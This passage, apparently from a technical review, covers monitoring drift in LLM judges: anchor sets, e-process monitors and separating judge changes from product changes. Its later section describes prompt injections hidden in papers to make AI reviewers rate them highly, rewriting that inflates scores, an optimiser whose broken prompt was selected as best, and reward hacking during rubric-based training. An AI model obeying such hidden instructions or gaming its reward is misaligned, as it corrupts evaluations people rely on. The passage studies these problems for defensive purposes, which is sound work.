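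The usual remedy is to predict each day's mean from the day before and chart the prediction errors, but the predictions also absorb part of any real change. With a correlation of 0.3 between consecutive days, a lasting rise of 0.1 in the mean raises the prediction error by 0.1 on the first day and by only 0.07 after that. Xie expects strong dependence in LLM products, where users react to earlier answers and one conversation shapes the next. He recommends testing for a change in how each score depends on past scores.

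Testing companies check for rater drift by rescoring old papers, and a team would check a new version of a judge the same way. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) shows that the choice of papers can create or hide apparent drift. In its example, papers are scored 1 or 2, and on rescoring half get a 1 and half get a 2, regardless of their original scores. The example's three cases differ only in which papers the company selects.

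| Papers selected | Average before | Average after | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% with a 1, 50% with a 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 | No drift |
| 10% with a 1, 90% with a 2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | Graders became stricter |
| 80% with a 1, 20% with a 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 | Graders became more lenient |

With 100 papers, both apparent changes are highly significant in a paired t-test, but they are caused by regression to the mean. Some papers with a high score got it by luck, and they usually score lower the second time. A team that rechecks only the answers its judge rated 5 sees the same effect, because a judge's scores also vary randomly. Selecting equal numbers of papers with each score also causes this problem whenever some scores are more common than others. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the paired t-test raised far too many false alarms with equal numbers per score, and about the right number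 when the selected papers matched the original score distribution.

Their solution is to compare like with like. The company needs a second score for some papers from the original period, given before anything could have changed. It takes all papers whose first score was k and compares two averages: the second scores from the original period and the new scores from today. Luck in the first score affects both averages equally, so a difference between them points to drift. A weighted sum then combines the results for all values of k:

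E = Σ_k w_k·(x̄_k − ȳ_k) / √(Σ_k w_k²·s_k²)

Here x̄_k and ȳ_k are the two averages, s_k is the standard error of their difference, and w_k is the share of papers that originally received score k. Without drift, E approximately follows a standard normal distribution. Across the simulations, this test's false alarm rate averaged about 2% however the company selected its papers, and it detected an average of 79% of real changes.

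Donoghue and Sgammato point out that the same issue arises when one scoring engine replaces another. With an LLM judge, the team can easily get the extra scores by running the old and new versions on the same items, as long as the old version is still available. Rescoring a random sample of old items also avoids the bias, though a small sample may contain very few of the rarest scores.

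## Has the judge changed, or the system it scores?

An alarm on a chart of judge scores doesn't show whether the product got worse or the judge got stricter. Yang and colleagues call this problem "evaluator-replacement ambiguity". A team can resolve much of it by having the current judge regularly re-score a fixed set of old outputs.

A stricter judge can also hide an improvement in the system. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied an AI agent that interviews job candidates for the recruitment firm micro1. Human reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews in 14 batches between March and August 2026. A second reviewer joined in May and scored the same batches an average of 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw average rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month over the whole period. After adjusting for the reviewers' severity, Zhang and Esposito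 found that the agent had improved by 0.53 standard deviations.

They could make this adjustment because the first reviewer scored part of every batch and the two reviewers overlapped in nine batches. They recommend the same overlap for LLM judges, since "a judge version is a rater". But hosted models can change without notice, so a team can't always plan an overlap.

### Fixed items as a reference

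An anchor set provides a permanent overlap. It consists of stored outputs with fixed human labels, which the current judge re-scores at regular intervals. Changes in the product or in what users ask can't affect these outputs, so if the judge's average on them falls by more than rerun noise would explain, the judge has changed.

In *Who Drifted*, Li turns this idea into a continuous monitor. Scores and labels run from 0 to 1, and each time the judge re-scores an anchor, the monitor records the gap

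g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2

Adding 1 and dividing by 2 keeps g between 0 and 1. Before monitoring starts, the team scores all the anchors and stores the average gap as a baseline. Only a change from this baseline causes an alarm, so a judge that has always scored 0.1 lower than people doesn't trigger one.

A team can detect a change without the human labels, as Sunkavalli's 20-essay monitor showed. The labels become useful after an alarm, when the team has to decide whether the new judge is closer to or further from human opinion than the old one.

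### Two monitors and a verdict

Li's full system monitors the product as well as the judge. A cheap judge scores every item, and a strong judge scores a random sample, 30% in the main experiments. The product monitor uses the strong judge's scores to correct the cheap judge's. It runs an e-process (the betting test from the previous section) for each combination of topic and quality rating, such as the helpfulness of creative writing, to check whether the strong judge's average has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level.

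Each topic needs its own test because the overall average dilutes a fall in one topic. When Li pooled the topics, the monitor never detected a mild fall that affected only one of them, even with the strong judge scoring 30% of items.

After every fifth item, the strong judge also re-scores one randomly chosen anchor. A second group of e-processes bets on the gap rising or falling for each rating. Five ratings and two directions make ten bets, and the alarm sounds when the wealth from any of them reaches 10/0.1 = 100. This limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm about the judge to 10%.

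A rule then combines the two alarms, using a guard window of W items:

| Product alarm | Anchor alarm | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | None |
| No | Yes | Judge |
| Yes | Before the product alarm, or up to W items after it | Judge |
| Yes | Not within W items of the product alarm | System |

If both alarms go off close together, the verdict is "judge", because the product monitor relies on the strong judge and its alarm is unreliable when that judge has changed. The product may also have become worse, but the team can find out only after it has dealt with the judge and set new baselines.

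If the judge has not changed, the chance of a "judge" verdict stays below 10% for any W. There is no matching guarantee for a judge that has changed.

### The race between the alarms

A judge that becomes stricter lowers the scores of live items and anchors alike, so both monitors start to gather evidence. The verdict depends on which alarm comes first and by how much:

P(verdict "system" when the judge changed) = P(T_product + W < T_anchor)

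Suppose the judge changes at item 300, the product alarm sounds at item 500 (T_product), and the anchor alarm sounds at item 735 (T_anchor). With a guard window of 50 items, the monitor wrongly returns "system" at item 550. With a window of 300, it is still waiting when the anchor alarm sounds, so it returns "judge".

Li tested this on two public datasets. HelpSteer2 contains chatbot responses that people rated for five qualities, such as helpfulness and correctness. The other contains summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DRs) that people rated for four qualities. Li used 1,498 items from each, with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite as the cheap one. Each run streamed 1,200 items, with a change after the first 300, and Li repeated every condition 60 times.

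The table shows the verdicts when Li artificially lowered the strong judge's scores by about 0.25, with a guard window of 50. Each cell gives the number of runs with each verdict, in the order "none", "system", "judge".

| What changed | HelpSteer2, 200 anchors, one every 5 items | HelpSteer2, 50 anchors, one every 20 items | TL;DR, 200 anchors, one every 5 items | TL;DR, 50 anchors, one every 20 items |
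|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58 / 0 / 2 | 60 / 0 / 0 | 58 / 0 / 2 | 60 / 0 / 0 |
| Product | 17 / 41 / 2 | 20 / 40 / 0 | 2 / 56 / 2 | 2 / 58 / 0 |
| Judge | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0 / 48 / 12 | 0 / 5 / 55 | 0 / 58 / 2 |
| Both | 0 / 0 / 60 | 0 / 50 / 10 | 0 / 1 / 59 | 0 / 54 / 6 |

With 50 anchors, the monitor wrongly gave the verdict "system" in 106 of the 120 runs in which only the judge had changed. It raised an alarm in all 120, so a team that counted only detections would think it worked perfectly. The anchor alarm came too late, a median of 420 to 440 items after the change, compared with 120 to 140 for the larger set.

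Here Li changed both the number of anchors and how often the judge re-scored them. Another test suggests that frequency matters more. Li kept 200 anchors, gave the judge a stricter prompt and varied only the frequency. On TL;DR, wrong "system" verdicts rose from at most 5% of runs with an anchor every five items to 42% with one every ten and 90% with one every twenty. This makes sense because each re-scoring adds evidence. In the 900 items after the change, the judge re-scores 180 anchors with one every five items, but only 45 with one every twenty.

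Increasing only the product monitor's sensitivity makes wrong verdicts more likely. On HelpSteer2, with an anchor every five items, the share of wrong verdicts rose from 7% to 33% when Li increased the strong judge's sample from 10% to 30% of items. A team that makes its product monitor more sensitive also has to re-score anchors more often or widen the guard window.

### A real version change and a stricter prompt

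Li also tested two real changes to the judge. In the first, Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. The new model was slightly more lenient, raising eight of the nine average ratings by 0.02 to 0.07. With 200 anchors and one re-scoring every five items, the monitor returned "judge" in 60 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 50 of 60 on TL;DR, and "none" in the other ten TL;DR runs. The median delay was about 500 items on HelpSteer2 and 555 on TL;DR. With 50 anchors and one re-scoring every 20 items, it detected the change in only four of 60 runs on each dataset.

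The 60 out of 60 may be slightly too high. Li reports 97% on HelpSteer2 in a separate comparison that excluded alarms raised before the change, so two of the 60 were probably false alarms.

The monitor never returned "system" after this version change, but that success is partly due to its design. The product monitor checks only for falling scores, and a more lenient judge mostly raises them. The product monitor therefore can't detect inflated scores either. A team concerned about inflation would have to add bets on rising scores, and a lenient judge could then cause wrong "system" verdicts too.

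The second change was a harder test of the verdicts. Li kept Gemini 3.1 Pro but told it to penalise every error and to choose the lower score when in doubt. Most average ratings fell by 0.04 to 0.15 on HelpSteer2, and all fell by 0.10 to 0.23 on TL;DR. The table shows in how many of 120 runs the monitor attributed the change in scores to the judge.

| Guard window | HelpSteer2 | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
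| 50 items | 91 | 115 |
| 150 items | 102 | 119 |
| 300 items | 110 | 120 |

Attribution was better on TL;DR because the larger shift triggered the anchor alarm sooner, after a median of 205 items instead of 370. A wider window didn't reduce the number of product declines the monitor detected, but it delayed "system" verdicts by up to 300 items. In half of these runs the product had also become worse, and Li counts "judge" as correct in those runs too, although a team that received that verdict would still have to discover the product's decline.

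These were simulations with stored scores. Li had each version of the judge score every item once, then drew 60 different streams from the results. The 60 runs therefore measure how reliably the method catches one particular version change, not what share of version changes it would catch.

Stored scores also remove rerun noise, which would affect a live monitor. In a later study of coding agents, three judges re-scored the same 100 pieces of work and repeated their earlier verdicts in 86% to 91% of cases. With a live judge, some of this noise would shift the baseline average, and an e-process that runs long enough will flag even a tiny lasting offset as a change. Scoring every anchor several times before monitoring starts makes the offset smaller.

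### Ordinary tests on the same anchors

The usefulness of an anchor set depends on the test applied to it. Li applied two older tests to the same anchor scores: the rolling z-test from the previous section and the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of the CUSUM chart. Li set the Page–Hinkley limit using 60 streams in which nothing changed. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 and then TL;DR.

| Method | False alarms when nothing changed | Version change detected | Stricter prompt detected |
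|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75% / 67% | 73% / 83% | 73% / 83% |
| Page–Hinkley test | 8% / 3% | 8% / 40% | 65% / 100% |
| E-process | 3% / 3% | 97% / 83% | 97% / 100% |

The rolling test's detection rates look respectable only because it raises so many alarms. The runs it failed were those in which it raised an alarm before the change, which happened in 16 of 60 runs on HelpSteer2 and 10 on TL;DR. The Page–Hinkley test raised few false alarms but missed most of the version changes. It also needs streams in which the judge is known to be stable, which a team just starting to monitor a judge may not have.

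### What the monitor costs

At the prices Li used, a call to the cheap judge cost $0.000195 and a call to the strong one cost $0.00156, eight times as much. If running the strong judge on every item costs 1, the cheap judge costs 0.125, the strong judge's 30% sample costs 0.30, and the anchors cost 0.20. The measured total was about 0.64, or roughly $1,000 per million items instead of $1,560. With the 300-item guard window, it was about 0.7. These figures exclude the cost of human labels.

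Li also tried a version that cost 0.21. It starts by having the strong judge score 2% of items, samples more as evidence of a problem builds up, and re-scores an anchor every 20 items. It missed most declines in the product.

Even the more expensive version missed 17 of 60 product declines on HelpSteer2 in the main test. When Li repeated the test for other topics and ratings, this version detected almost no declines in complexity, verbosity or any rating of mathematical answers. A verdict of "none" is therefore weak evidence that the product is still good.

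### An unchanged judge can make different errors

A "system" verdict means only that something about the incoming items has changed their scores. The cause could be a worse product, harder requests within a topic, or manipulated outputs, none of which affect the anchors. It could also be a new style of output that the same judge scores less accurately.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) argues that a fixed judge's biases cancel when it compares two versions of a model, as long as the biases are the same before and after. Its evidence is that the measured difference between two samples from the same model is zero. But samples from one model share a style, so any bias towards that style affects both equally. The assumption needs testing on two versions that write differently.

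Jiapeng Li (2026) ran such a test in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*. Three judges assessed code that 35 versions of a coding agent had written to fix 250 software problems, and automated tests showed which fixes worked. The share of failed fixes that a judge accepted varied widely between versions, from 2% to 69% when GPT-6 Sol was the judge. It was higher for versions that solved more problems, apparently because the failed fixes of better agents look more convincing. The average rank correlation was 0.82 after controlling for the problem, and a second group of eight agents gave a correlation of 0.94.

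When a team upgrades its agent, the judge's scores can therefore rise by more than the agent has improved, while the anchors correctly show that the judge hasn't changed. One upgrade in the study changed the share of fixes that passed the tests by −0.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of −5.2 to +4.4. Scores from GPT-5 mini showed an improvement of 8.0 points and those from GPT-6 Sol showed 9.6, both statistically significant. Across 60 combinations of judge and upgrade, the judges' scores showed eight significant improvements that the test results did not confirm, although the pass rate also rose in six of them.

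The automated tests are sometimes wrong too. When GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of failed fixes that most judges had accepted, it disputed the test result for 23% of them. It disputed results about equally often for weak and strong agents, so its review gives no evidence that faulty tests explain the pattern. No human reviewer has checked these labels.

A customer-service comparison shows how an unchanged judge can pick the wrong system. On retail tasks, a check of the final database showed GPT-4o succeeding 9 percentage points less often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the judge, GPT-6 Sol, put GPT-4o 17.8 points ahead. The written policy prohibited agents from using a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. Claude did this in every conversation, and GPT-4o did it much less. The database check ignored the rule, while the judge's prompt asked whether the agent had followed the policy.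 Almost a third of the judge's explanations for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited this rule. The judge was arguably right about the policy, but it was measuring something different from task success. An anchor set would have revealed this only if it included conversations in which the agent broke the rule.

Reusing the judge's error rates from the previous version to correct the comparison can make it less accurate. On the coding tasks, this correction increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Jiapeng Li recommends labelling both versions' outputs on the same randomly chosen tasks. Adding the judge's scores does little to reduce the labelling needed. With 80 labelled tasks, combining labels and judge scores gave confidence intervals 14.2 points wide, compared with 14.9 for labels alone. In a typical case, detecting a five-point difference within a pool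 of 300 tasks would require labelling about 200 of them.

Such an audit also goes out of date. Zhang and Esposito found that their interviewing agent's quality changed even between recorded software releases. They estimate that after about five weeks, uncertainty about its current quality was as large as the biggest change they had seen from a release. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on a few sudden changes.

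### Which items to use as anchors

Anchors should cover the kinds of input the judge receives. An anchor set of code reviews, for example, would not have shown the collapse of Mistral-Small's scores on research proposals.

Suppose a judge starts scoring only coding answers 0.2 lower, and coding is one of six equally common topics. The average over all anchors then falls by 0.033. The number of scores an e-process needs to detect a shift grows roughly with the inverse square of its size, so detecting this fall would take about 36 times as many anchor scores as detecting a fall of 0.2 on every topic. The product monitor tests coding separately and raises its alarm much sooner, so the verdict is likely to be "system" even though the judge changed. If the anchors include no coding answers, the anchor alarm can't detect the change.

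If each topic's anchors were tested separately, each topic would receive a sixth of the anchor scores, and the alarm limit would rise from 100 to 600 to allow for six times as many bets. Detecting the coding change would then take about eight times as many anchor scores as detecting the same change in every topic, compared with 36 times as many when the anchors are pooled. Yitao Li chose one pooled set on the assumption that most judge changes affect every topic.

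The anchors also need to vary in quality. Averaging the scores of weak and strong anchors separately would reveal opposite shifts like those between the two Gemma versions, which mostly cancel in an overall average.

Zhang and Yang put the minimum at about 24 anchors, with a planned mix of sound, flawed and ordinary items. That number works for judges that still separate good items from bad. When they resampled their anchors, the collapsed Mistral judge failed their test of this separation only 51% of the time, although its scores were obviously concentrated. They advise checking a larger sample of live items whenever an anchor result is close to a threshold. A small set can show whether a planned upgrade has caused a large shift, but Yitao Li's results suggest that a continuous monitor needs many more anchor scores to catch a subtle one.

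### When anchors leak into training data

A new judge's training data may include the anchors. If it also includes their human labels, the judge could score the anchors more like people do without becoming more accurate on new items. The anchor scores could then shift and cause an alarm when live scores have not changed, or they could hide a real change because the judge reproduces the old labels. The risk is greatest with public datasets. HelpSteer2, one of the two datasets in *Who Drifted*, was published for training models that score responses.

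Zhang and Yang looked for signs of this by asking judges to identify research proposals and checking the titles they gave. Qwen 3.6 recognised 29% of the proposals and Qwen 3.5 recognised 12%. The two versions' scores differed by 0.155 standard deviations more on recognised proposals than on the others. Recognition may not be the cause, because the recognised proposals were older and human reviewers had scored them higher. When Zhang and Yang disguised the titles, the result suggested that recognition had an effect but was too uncertain to confirm it.

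Asking a judge whether it recognises an item is unreliable, since Gemma 3 claimed to recognise 36% of the proposals but could not prove it. Private anchors from a team's own product are safer. The team can also write a few new items of similar difficulty and check whether a new judge's scores shift by the same amount on the new items as on the old anchors.

### When human standards change

Human labels can go out of date even if nobody has seen them. In *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, Zheng (2026) found this kind of drift among reviewers for ICLR, a machine learning conference. The study reverses the anchor method by using a fixed judge to detect drift in people. Within a few months, a language model had used one prompt to review submissions from 2018 to 2025, so its standards were the same for every year. Zheng compared its scores with 124,615 human reviews.

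In 2018, human reviewers scored a submission 0.142 standard deviations higher when its abstract used one standard deviation more long, non-technical words, after controlling for other features of the abstract. By 2025 this association had disappeared (−0.015). In the model's scores, it barely changed, from 0.080 to 0.082. Zheng suggests that reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate prose once AI could produce it easily. The yearly estimates are noisy, and the human figure had already dropped to 0.018 in 2020, so the timing is less certain than the overall decline. The comparison also assumes that changes in the submissions did not push the human and model results in opposite directions.

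A judge that learned from the 2018 scores would still reward long words. An anchor set labeled in 2018 would not reveal the problem, because neither the judge nor the labels would have changed. If the team then updated the judge to match current opinion, its scores on the anchor set would trigger an alarm, and the better judge could look worse when compared with the old labels.

Re-labelling some of the old anchors is a direct way to check for this. The outputs are fixed, so if people's new labels differ from the old ones by more than labellers usually disagree, the human standard has moved. Adding more reviewers to current work doesn't help if they have all changed together. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that they could not distinguish drift shared by both their reviewers from a change in the agent.

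Some standards change on a known date, as when a company rewrites its refund policy. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) recommends recording which version of a policy was in force when each output was scored. If the team also records the policy version for each anchor label, it knows which labels to replace after a policy change.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) treats a fall in agreement between human labellers and the judge as a possible fault in either, so low agreement leads to an investigation of both. In its process, one person labels each sampled conversation without seeing the judge's verdict, and a second person settles any disagreement.

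### Replacing anchors without losing the baseline

New products and new kinds of request eventually make any anchor set unrepresentative. Netflix therefore has people label about 300 explanations a week, with extra weight on newer titles, and adds them to its benchmark. Kong and colleagues report that the judge stayed within the range of human disagreement in every weekly sample during a large online test. But when a benchmark gains items every week, a change in the judge's average score could come from the new items rather than the judge. A team that does this also needs a separate fixed set to detect changes in the judge.

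Replacing the whole fixed set at once can also hide gradual drift. Suppose a judge becomes 0.02 more lenient every quarter, and the team chooses new anchors and a new baseline each time. No comparison shows a shift of more than 0.02, but after a year the judge has moved by 0.08, more than any average rating moved in the real version change that Li tested. The team can see the total shift if it keeps some of the original anchors with their original baseline.

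The same judge should also score both the old and new anchors for a while. If the team changes the judge and the anchors on the same day, it can't tell which change moved the average. Each restart of the e-process brings another chance of a false alarm. If that chance is 10% per restart, four restarts a year allow up to a 40% chance of at least one false alarm, so a team that wants a yearly chance of at most 10% should allow only 2.5% per restart.

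## What do attacks, and training against a judge, do to its scores?

Anchors show whether the judge has changed, but most manipulation changes the outputs the judge reads and leaves the anchors unchanged. Someone can insert scoring instructions for the judge into an output, or rewrite the output to look better without being better. Someone with access to the judge can alter its prompt, its reference answers or the software that records its scores. Training a model on the judge's scores also often inflates them unintentionally.

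Al Masoud and colleagues distinguish attacks on a judge from attacks that use a judge as a tool. In Best-of-N, for example, an attacker can use a judge to pick out the most harmful response. Only attacks on a judge aim to change its scores.

### Hidden instructions in research papers

Inserted text is well documented in peer review. Some reviewers ask an LLM to review and rate a submitted paper. The LLM receives the request and the paper as one stream of text and can't reliably tell which parts are instructions. An author can exploit this by adding an instruction that human readers can't see.

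In July 2025, Lin searched public preprints for phrases typical of hidden prompts and found 18 papers with hidden instructions (*Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, 2026). Ten asked only for a positive review, three asked for a recommendation to accept, and two asked for both. The other three outlined the review, with strengths to praise and only trivial weaknesses to mention. Seven of the 18 used identical wording, which Lin takes as a sign that authors copied from one another. All 18 were on arXiv, and the same searches found none on four other preprint servers.

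The true number is probably higher, because Lin searched only for certain phrases, and authors can remove the text before they post a paper publicly. The audit counts attempts, so it doesn't show whether any influenced a real review.

Such text often works in experiments. Lin cites a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues in which it raised ratings from 5.34 to 7.99. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers submitted to the 2024 ICLR conference, with and without inserted text. The conference allows ratings of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, and a 6 or higher favours acceptance. Text asking for high ratings raised the share of papers with an accepting rating from 54% to 100% with GPT-5 mini as the reviewer, and from 94% to 100% with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

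*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with 12 models and 898 papers from the ICLR and NeurIPS conferences. It measured the share of papers rated below 8 by each model that the same model rated 8 or higher once they contained a hidden instruction. The share was 67% for GPT-4o mini and 71% for Gemini 3 Flash, but less than 2% for GPT-5.4. It also varied between sets of papers. For GPT-4o mini, it was 94% on NeurIPS 2022 papers but only 26% on ICLR 2025 papers. An attack's success rate on one set of papers is therefore a poor guide to its success rate on another, even with the same judge.

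Most of the ratings that rose ended up near the top of the scale. With GPT-4o mini, 67.7% of low-rated papers received a higher rating, and nearly all of those (67.3% of low-rated papers) received at least an 8. The ICLR scale contributes to this pattern because the next rating above 6 is 8.

Inserted text may also soften a review without changing its rating. With Claude Haiku 4.5, only about one in ten low-rated papers received a higher rating, but 39% of low-rated papers received a review with fewer negative comments. Some of that 39% is probably random variation between reviews, because a second review of an unaltered paper would also often contain fewer criticisms than the first.

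### Failed attacks and judges with no room to rise

Some hidden instructions had little or no effect. *Publish to Perish* (Collu, Salviati and colleagues, 2025) tested an instruction from real preprints on two papers, with five runs each. The average rating rose from 8.3 to 8.7 on one paper and stayed at 8 on the other. In Lin's own test, hidden instructions didn't change the output when the user explicitly asked for a negative or critical review. Hidden text may also never reach the model, since some software reads each page as an image and picks up only what a person could see.

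Three of Keuper's ten models barely reacted to the inserted text, giving accepting ratings to between 5% and 17% of papers whatever it asked for. But the same three gave ratings that don't exist on the conference's scale, usually a 4, in 56% to 70% of reviews. Keuper speculates that a model that follows instructions precisely is easier to manipulate. If so, the link doesn't always hold, because GPT-5.4 is much more capable than those three models and was one of the most resistant in the later study.

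An unchanged average is weak evidence that an attack failed, because many AI reviewers give high ratings to almost everything. Collu and colleagues tested two papers that the conference had rejected, and the model rated both 8 or higher before anyone tampered with them. Keuper told the models that ICLR accepts fewer than 25% of papers, but four of the ten still gave accepting ratings to between 94% and 99% of papers with no inserted text. Of the ratings from human reviewers, 43% were accepting. Keuper's summary gives a figure of over 95% for many models, but only two of the ten exceeded 95%.

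A judge that already accepts nearly everything can be easy to manipulate without showing much inflation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance share started at 94%, so it could rise by only six points. When the inserted text asked for low ratings instead, the share fell to 0%, so the model was following the text.

The ceiling matters even more when only some submissions contain hidden text. Suppose a conference tracks the share of papers accepted in each batch of 1,000 and sets an alarm at three standard errors above the normal share. If the judge normally accepts 54%, the threshold is 4.7 points above normal. Hidden text raises a paper's chance of acceptance by 46 points on average, so the share reaches the threshold when about 10% of papers contain it. If the judge normally accepts 94%, the threshold is only 2.3 points above normal, but hidden text raises a paper's chance of acceptance by just six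 points on average, so about 38% of papers would have to contain it to reach the threshold.

Acceptance can also rise without an attack, when AI reviewing spreads. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, describes a study of ICLR 2024 by Russo Latona and colleagues. The study estimated that AI had helped write at least 15.8% of reviews. Papers with such a review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

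### Better presentation, same content

An author can raise a score without giving the judge any instructions, by changing how a paper presents the same results. This is harder to classify as manipulation, because clearer writing is a real improvement and can make errors easier to find. Wang and colleagues count a revision as manipulation if it targets the judge's reaction and leaves the paper's claims no better supported by the evidence.

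Researchers can test whether rewriting alone raises a paper's score by keeping its methods, data, figures, equations and results fixed. In one such experiment in the survey, Yang and colleagues repeatedly revised papers in response to AI reviews. Ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points on a ten-point scale, and the team counted 75.1% of its attempts as successful. Some criticisms became milder or disappeared, even though the limitations they described remained. Baumann and colleagues also rewrote papers without changing their scientific content and found an average gain of 0.45 points.

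These gains alone don't prove that the judges were wrong, since the rewritten papers may have been easier to follow. A study by Dycke and Gurevych, also in the survey, gives a stronger reason to doubt the judges. They made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 of them, the edit removed or broke evidence that an important claim depended on, and the other 540 edits didn't affect the paper's soundness. The AI reviewers' scores showed no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of edit. If judges don't lower their scores when evidence is missing, they probably didn't score the rewritten papers higher because the evidence was clearer.

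The Review Arcade study found that repeatedly revising a paper against an LLM reviewer improved its evaluation in some cases but not consistently. In LLM-REVal, the reviewer's feedback led to real corrections but also revealed preferences that an author could exploit. A higher score after revision can therefore reflect a better paper, a manipulated judge, or both.

Rewriting has a smaller and more spread-out effect on the distribution than a successful hidden instruction. If ratings move in steps of two, an average gain of 0.45 could mean that 22.5% of papers move up one step and the rest stay where they were. Rewriting is also legal, cheap and easy to copy, so such gains would probably appear gradually as more authors learned what raises the judge's scores. They could also last for years, as the fixed judge's preference for long words did in Zheng's study.

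### Changes to the judge

Tampering with the judge can affect every item it scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes accidental cases, but someone who wanted to raise scores could change the same parts of the system. Wahi ran software that automatically improved AI agents and judges. An LLM rewrote a prompt, a test measured the result, and the software kept whichever version scored best.

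In one case, an optimiser was revising the prompt of a judge that rated qualities of code from 1 to 5, and the test compared the judge's ratings with those of human experts. The optimiser replaced the whole rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose with no ratings, and the software recorded a 3 for each missing rating. The experts' ratings were closer to 3 than the original judge's 4s and 5s were, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points. The software selected the broken prompt as the best, and only a human audit caught the mistake.

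A chart of the average error would have shown a small improvement, but a chart of the scores' standard deviation would have dropped to zero, because the scores would have collapsed to a single value. The case also shows that software can record missing scores as ordinary ones. If it had marked them as missing, the judge's failure would have been obvious.

In another case, some of the reference answers were wrong. Lawyers and other reviewers had marked contract clauses as acceptable or not, but the software that imported their decisions recorded "acceptable" whenever a certain piece of text was absent. An agent that correctly reported missing tax clauses lost marks for doing so. The optimiser removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised the agent's score but made it worse at its job. The fault affected scores only on items with a wrong reference answer, so its effect on the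 total could have been small.

Anchors can reveal this kind of tampering, but they have to go through the same prompt and software as live items, because a separate test script would miss a fault in the production system. Even then, anchors with correct labels wouldn't expose a wrong reference answer for a different item.

### How training turns a preference into a habit

A judge's small errors become more important when a model trains on its scores. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, studied training with rubrics. Each prompt comes with a list of criteria, such as "well-organized", and the judge marks each criterion as satisfied (s_k = 1) or not (s_k = 0). The reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer satisfies:

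R = Σ_k w_k·s_k / Σ_k w_k

where w_k is the weight of criterion k. The training method, GRPO, generated 16 answers to each prompt and compared their rewards with one another:

A_i = (R_i − μ)/σ

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the 16 rewards. Training makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely.

Suppose all 16 answers are equally good, but the judge marks only the eight that open with a bulleted summary as "well-organized". Those eight get a reward of 0.7 and the other eight get 0.6. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so A_i is +1 for the answers with a summary and −1 for the rest. These values would be the same if the rewards were 0.601 and 0.600, because dividing by σ removes the size of the difference. A slight preference can therefore produce a strong push towards bulleted summaries. Generic criteria like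 this one recur across many prompts, so the same shortcut earns reward on many of them.

### The gap between the training judge and a reference judge

To measure the damage, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they gave each model questions from a different benchmark and had both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is a stronger model that costs 20 times as much and was not used in the training.

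On HealthBench-Hard, a set of 1,000 medical prompts, both judges' scores rose at first. The reference judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had declined by step 600, when training ended, while the training judge's score kept climbing to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the reference judge's score fell more, from 67.5% to about 46%.

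The size of the gap matters less than the way the two scores move. Let q_t be the true quality at step t, and let a_t and b_t be the biases of the training judge and the reference judge:

training judge's score = q_t + a_t

reference judge's score = q_t + b_t

The gap is a_t − b_t. If one judge is always 30 points more lenient than the other, the gap stays at 30 points however much the quality changes. If the gap widens, at least one of the biases has changed. If the reference judge's bias is constant, its falling score means quality has fallen too.

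The reference judge's bias may not be constant, since an unchanged judge's errors can depend on which system it scores, as in Jiapeng Li's study of coding agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 may likewise have scored more harshly as the model's style changed, which could have lowered its scores without any loss of quality. Yang and colleagues looked for other evidence and found that the model's answers had become less varied and more like templates. The criteria that only the training judge marked as satisfied also suggested shortcuts of this kind.

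The reward on the medical training prompts averaged 98% between steps 400 and 600 while the reference score on the other benchmark was falling, so the training reward did not reveal the decline.

Yang and colleagues propose removing randomly chosen criteria from the reward at each step, so that no shortcut earns reward every time. All 16 answers to a prompt are still scored on the same criteria. The table compares ordinary training of the 8-billion-parameter model with training that dropped about half of the criteria. All figures are percentages except the gap, which is in percentage points. The last three rows are averages over steps 400 to 600.

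| Measure | Medical, all criteria | Medical, half dropped | Science, all criteria | Science, half dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reference score | 31.2 | 31.5 | 67.5 | 69.8 |
| Late reference score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Late gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Late reward on training prompts | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropping criteria slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On ResearchQA, the reference score fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria counted. The rewards on the training prompts were almost the same with either method, so you couldn't tell from them which model was better.

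### Copied answers and missing scores

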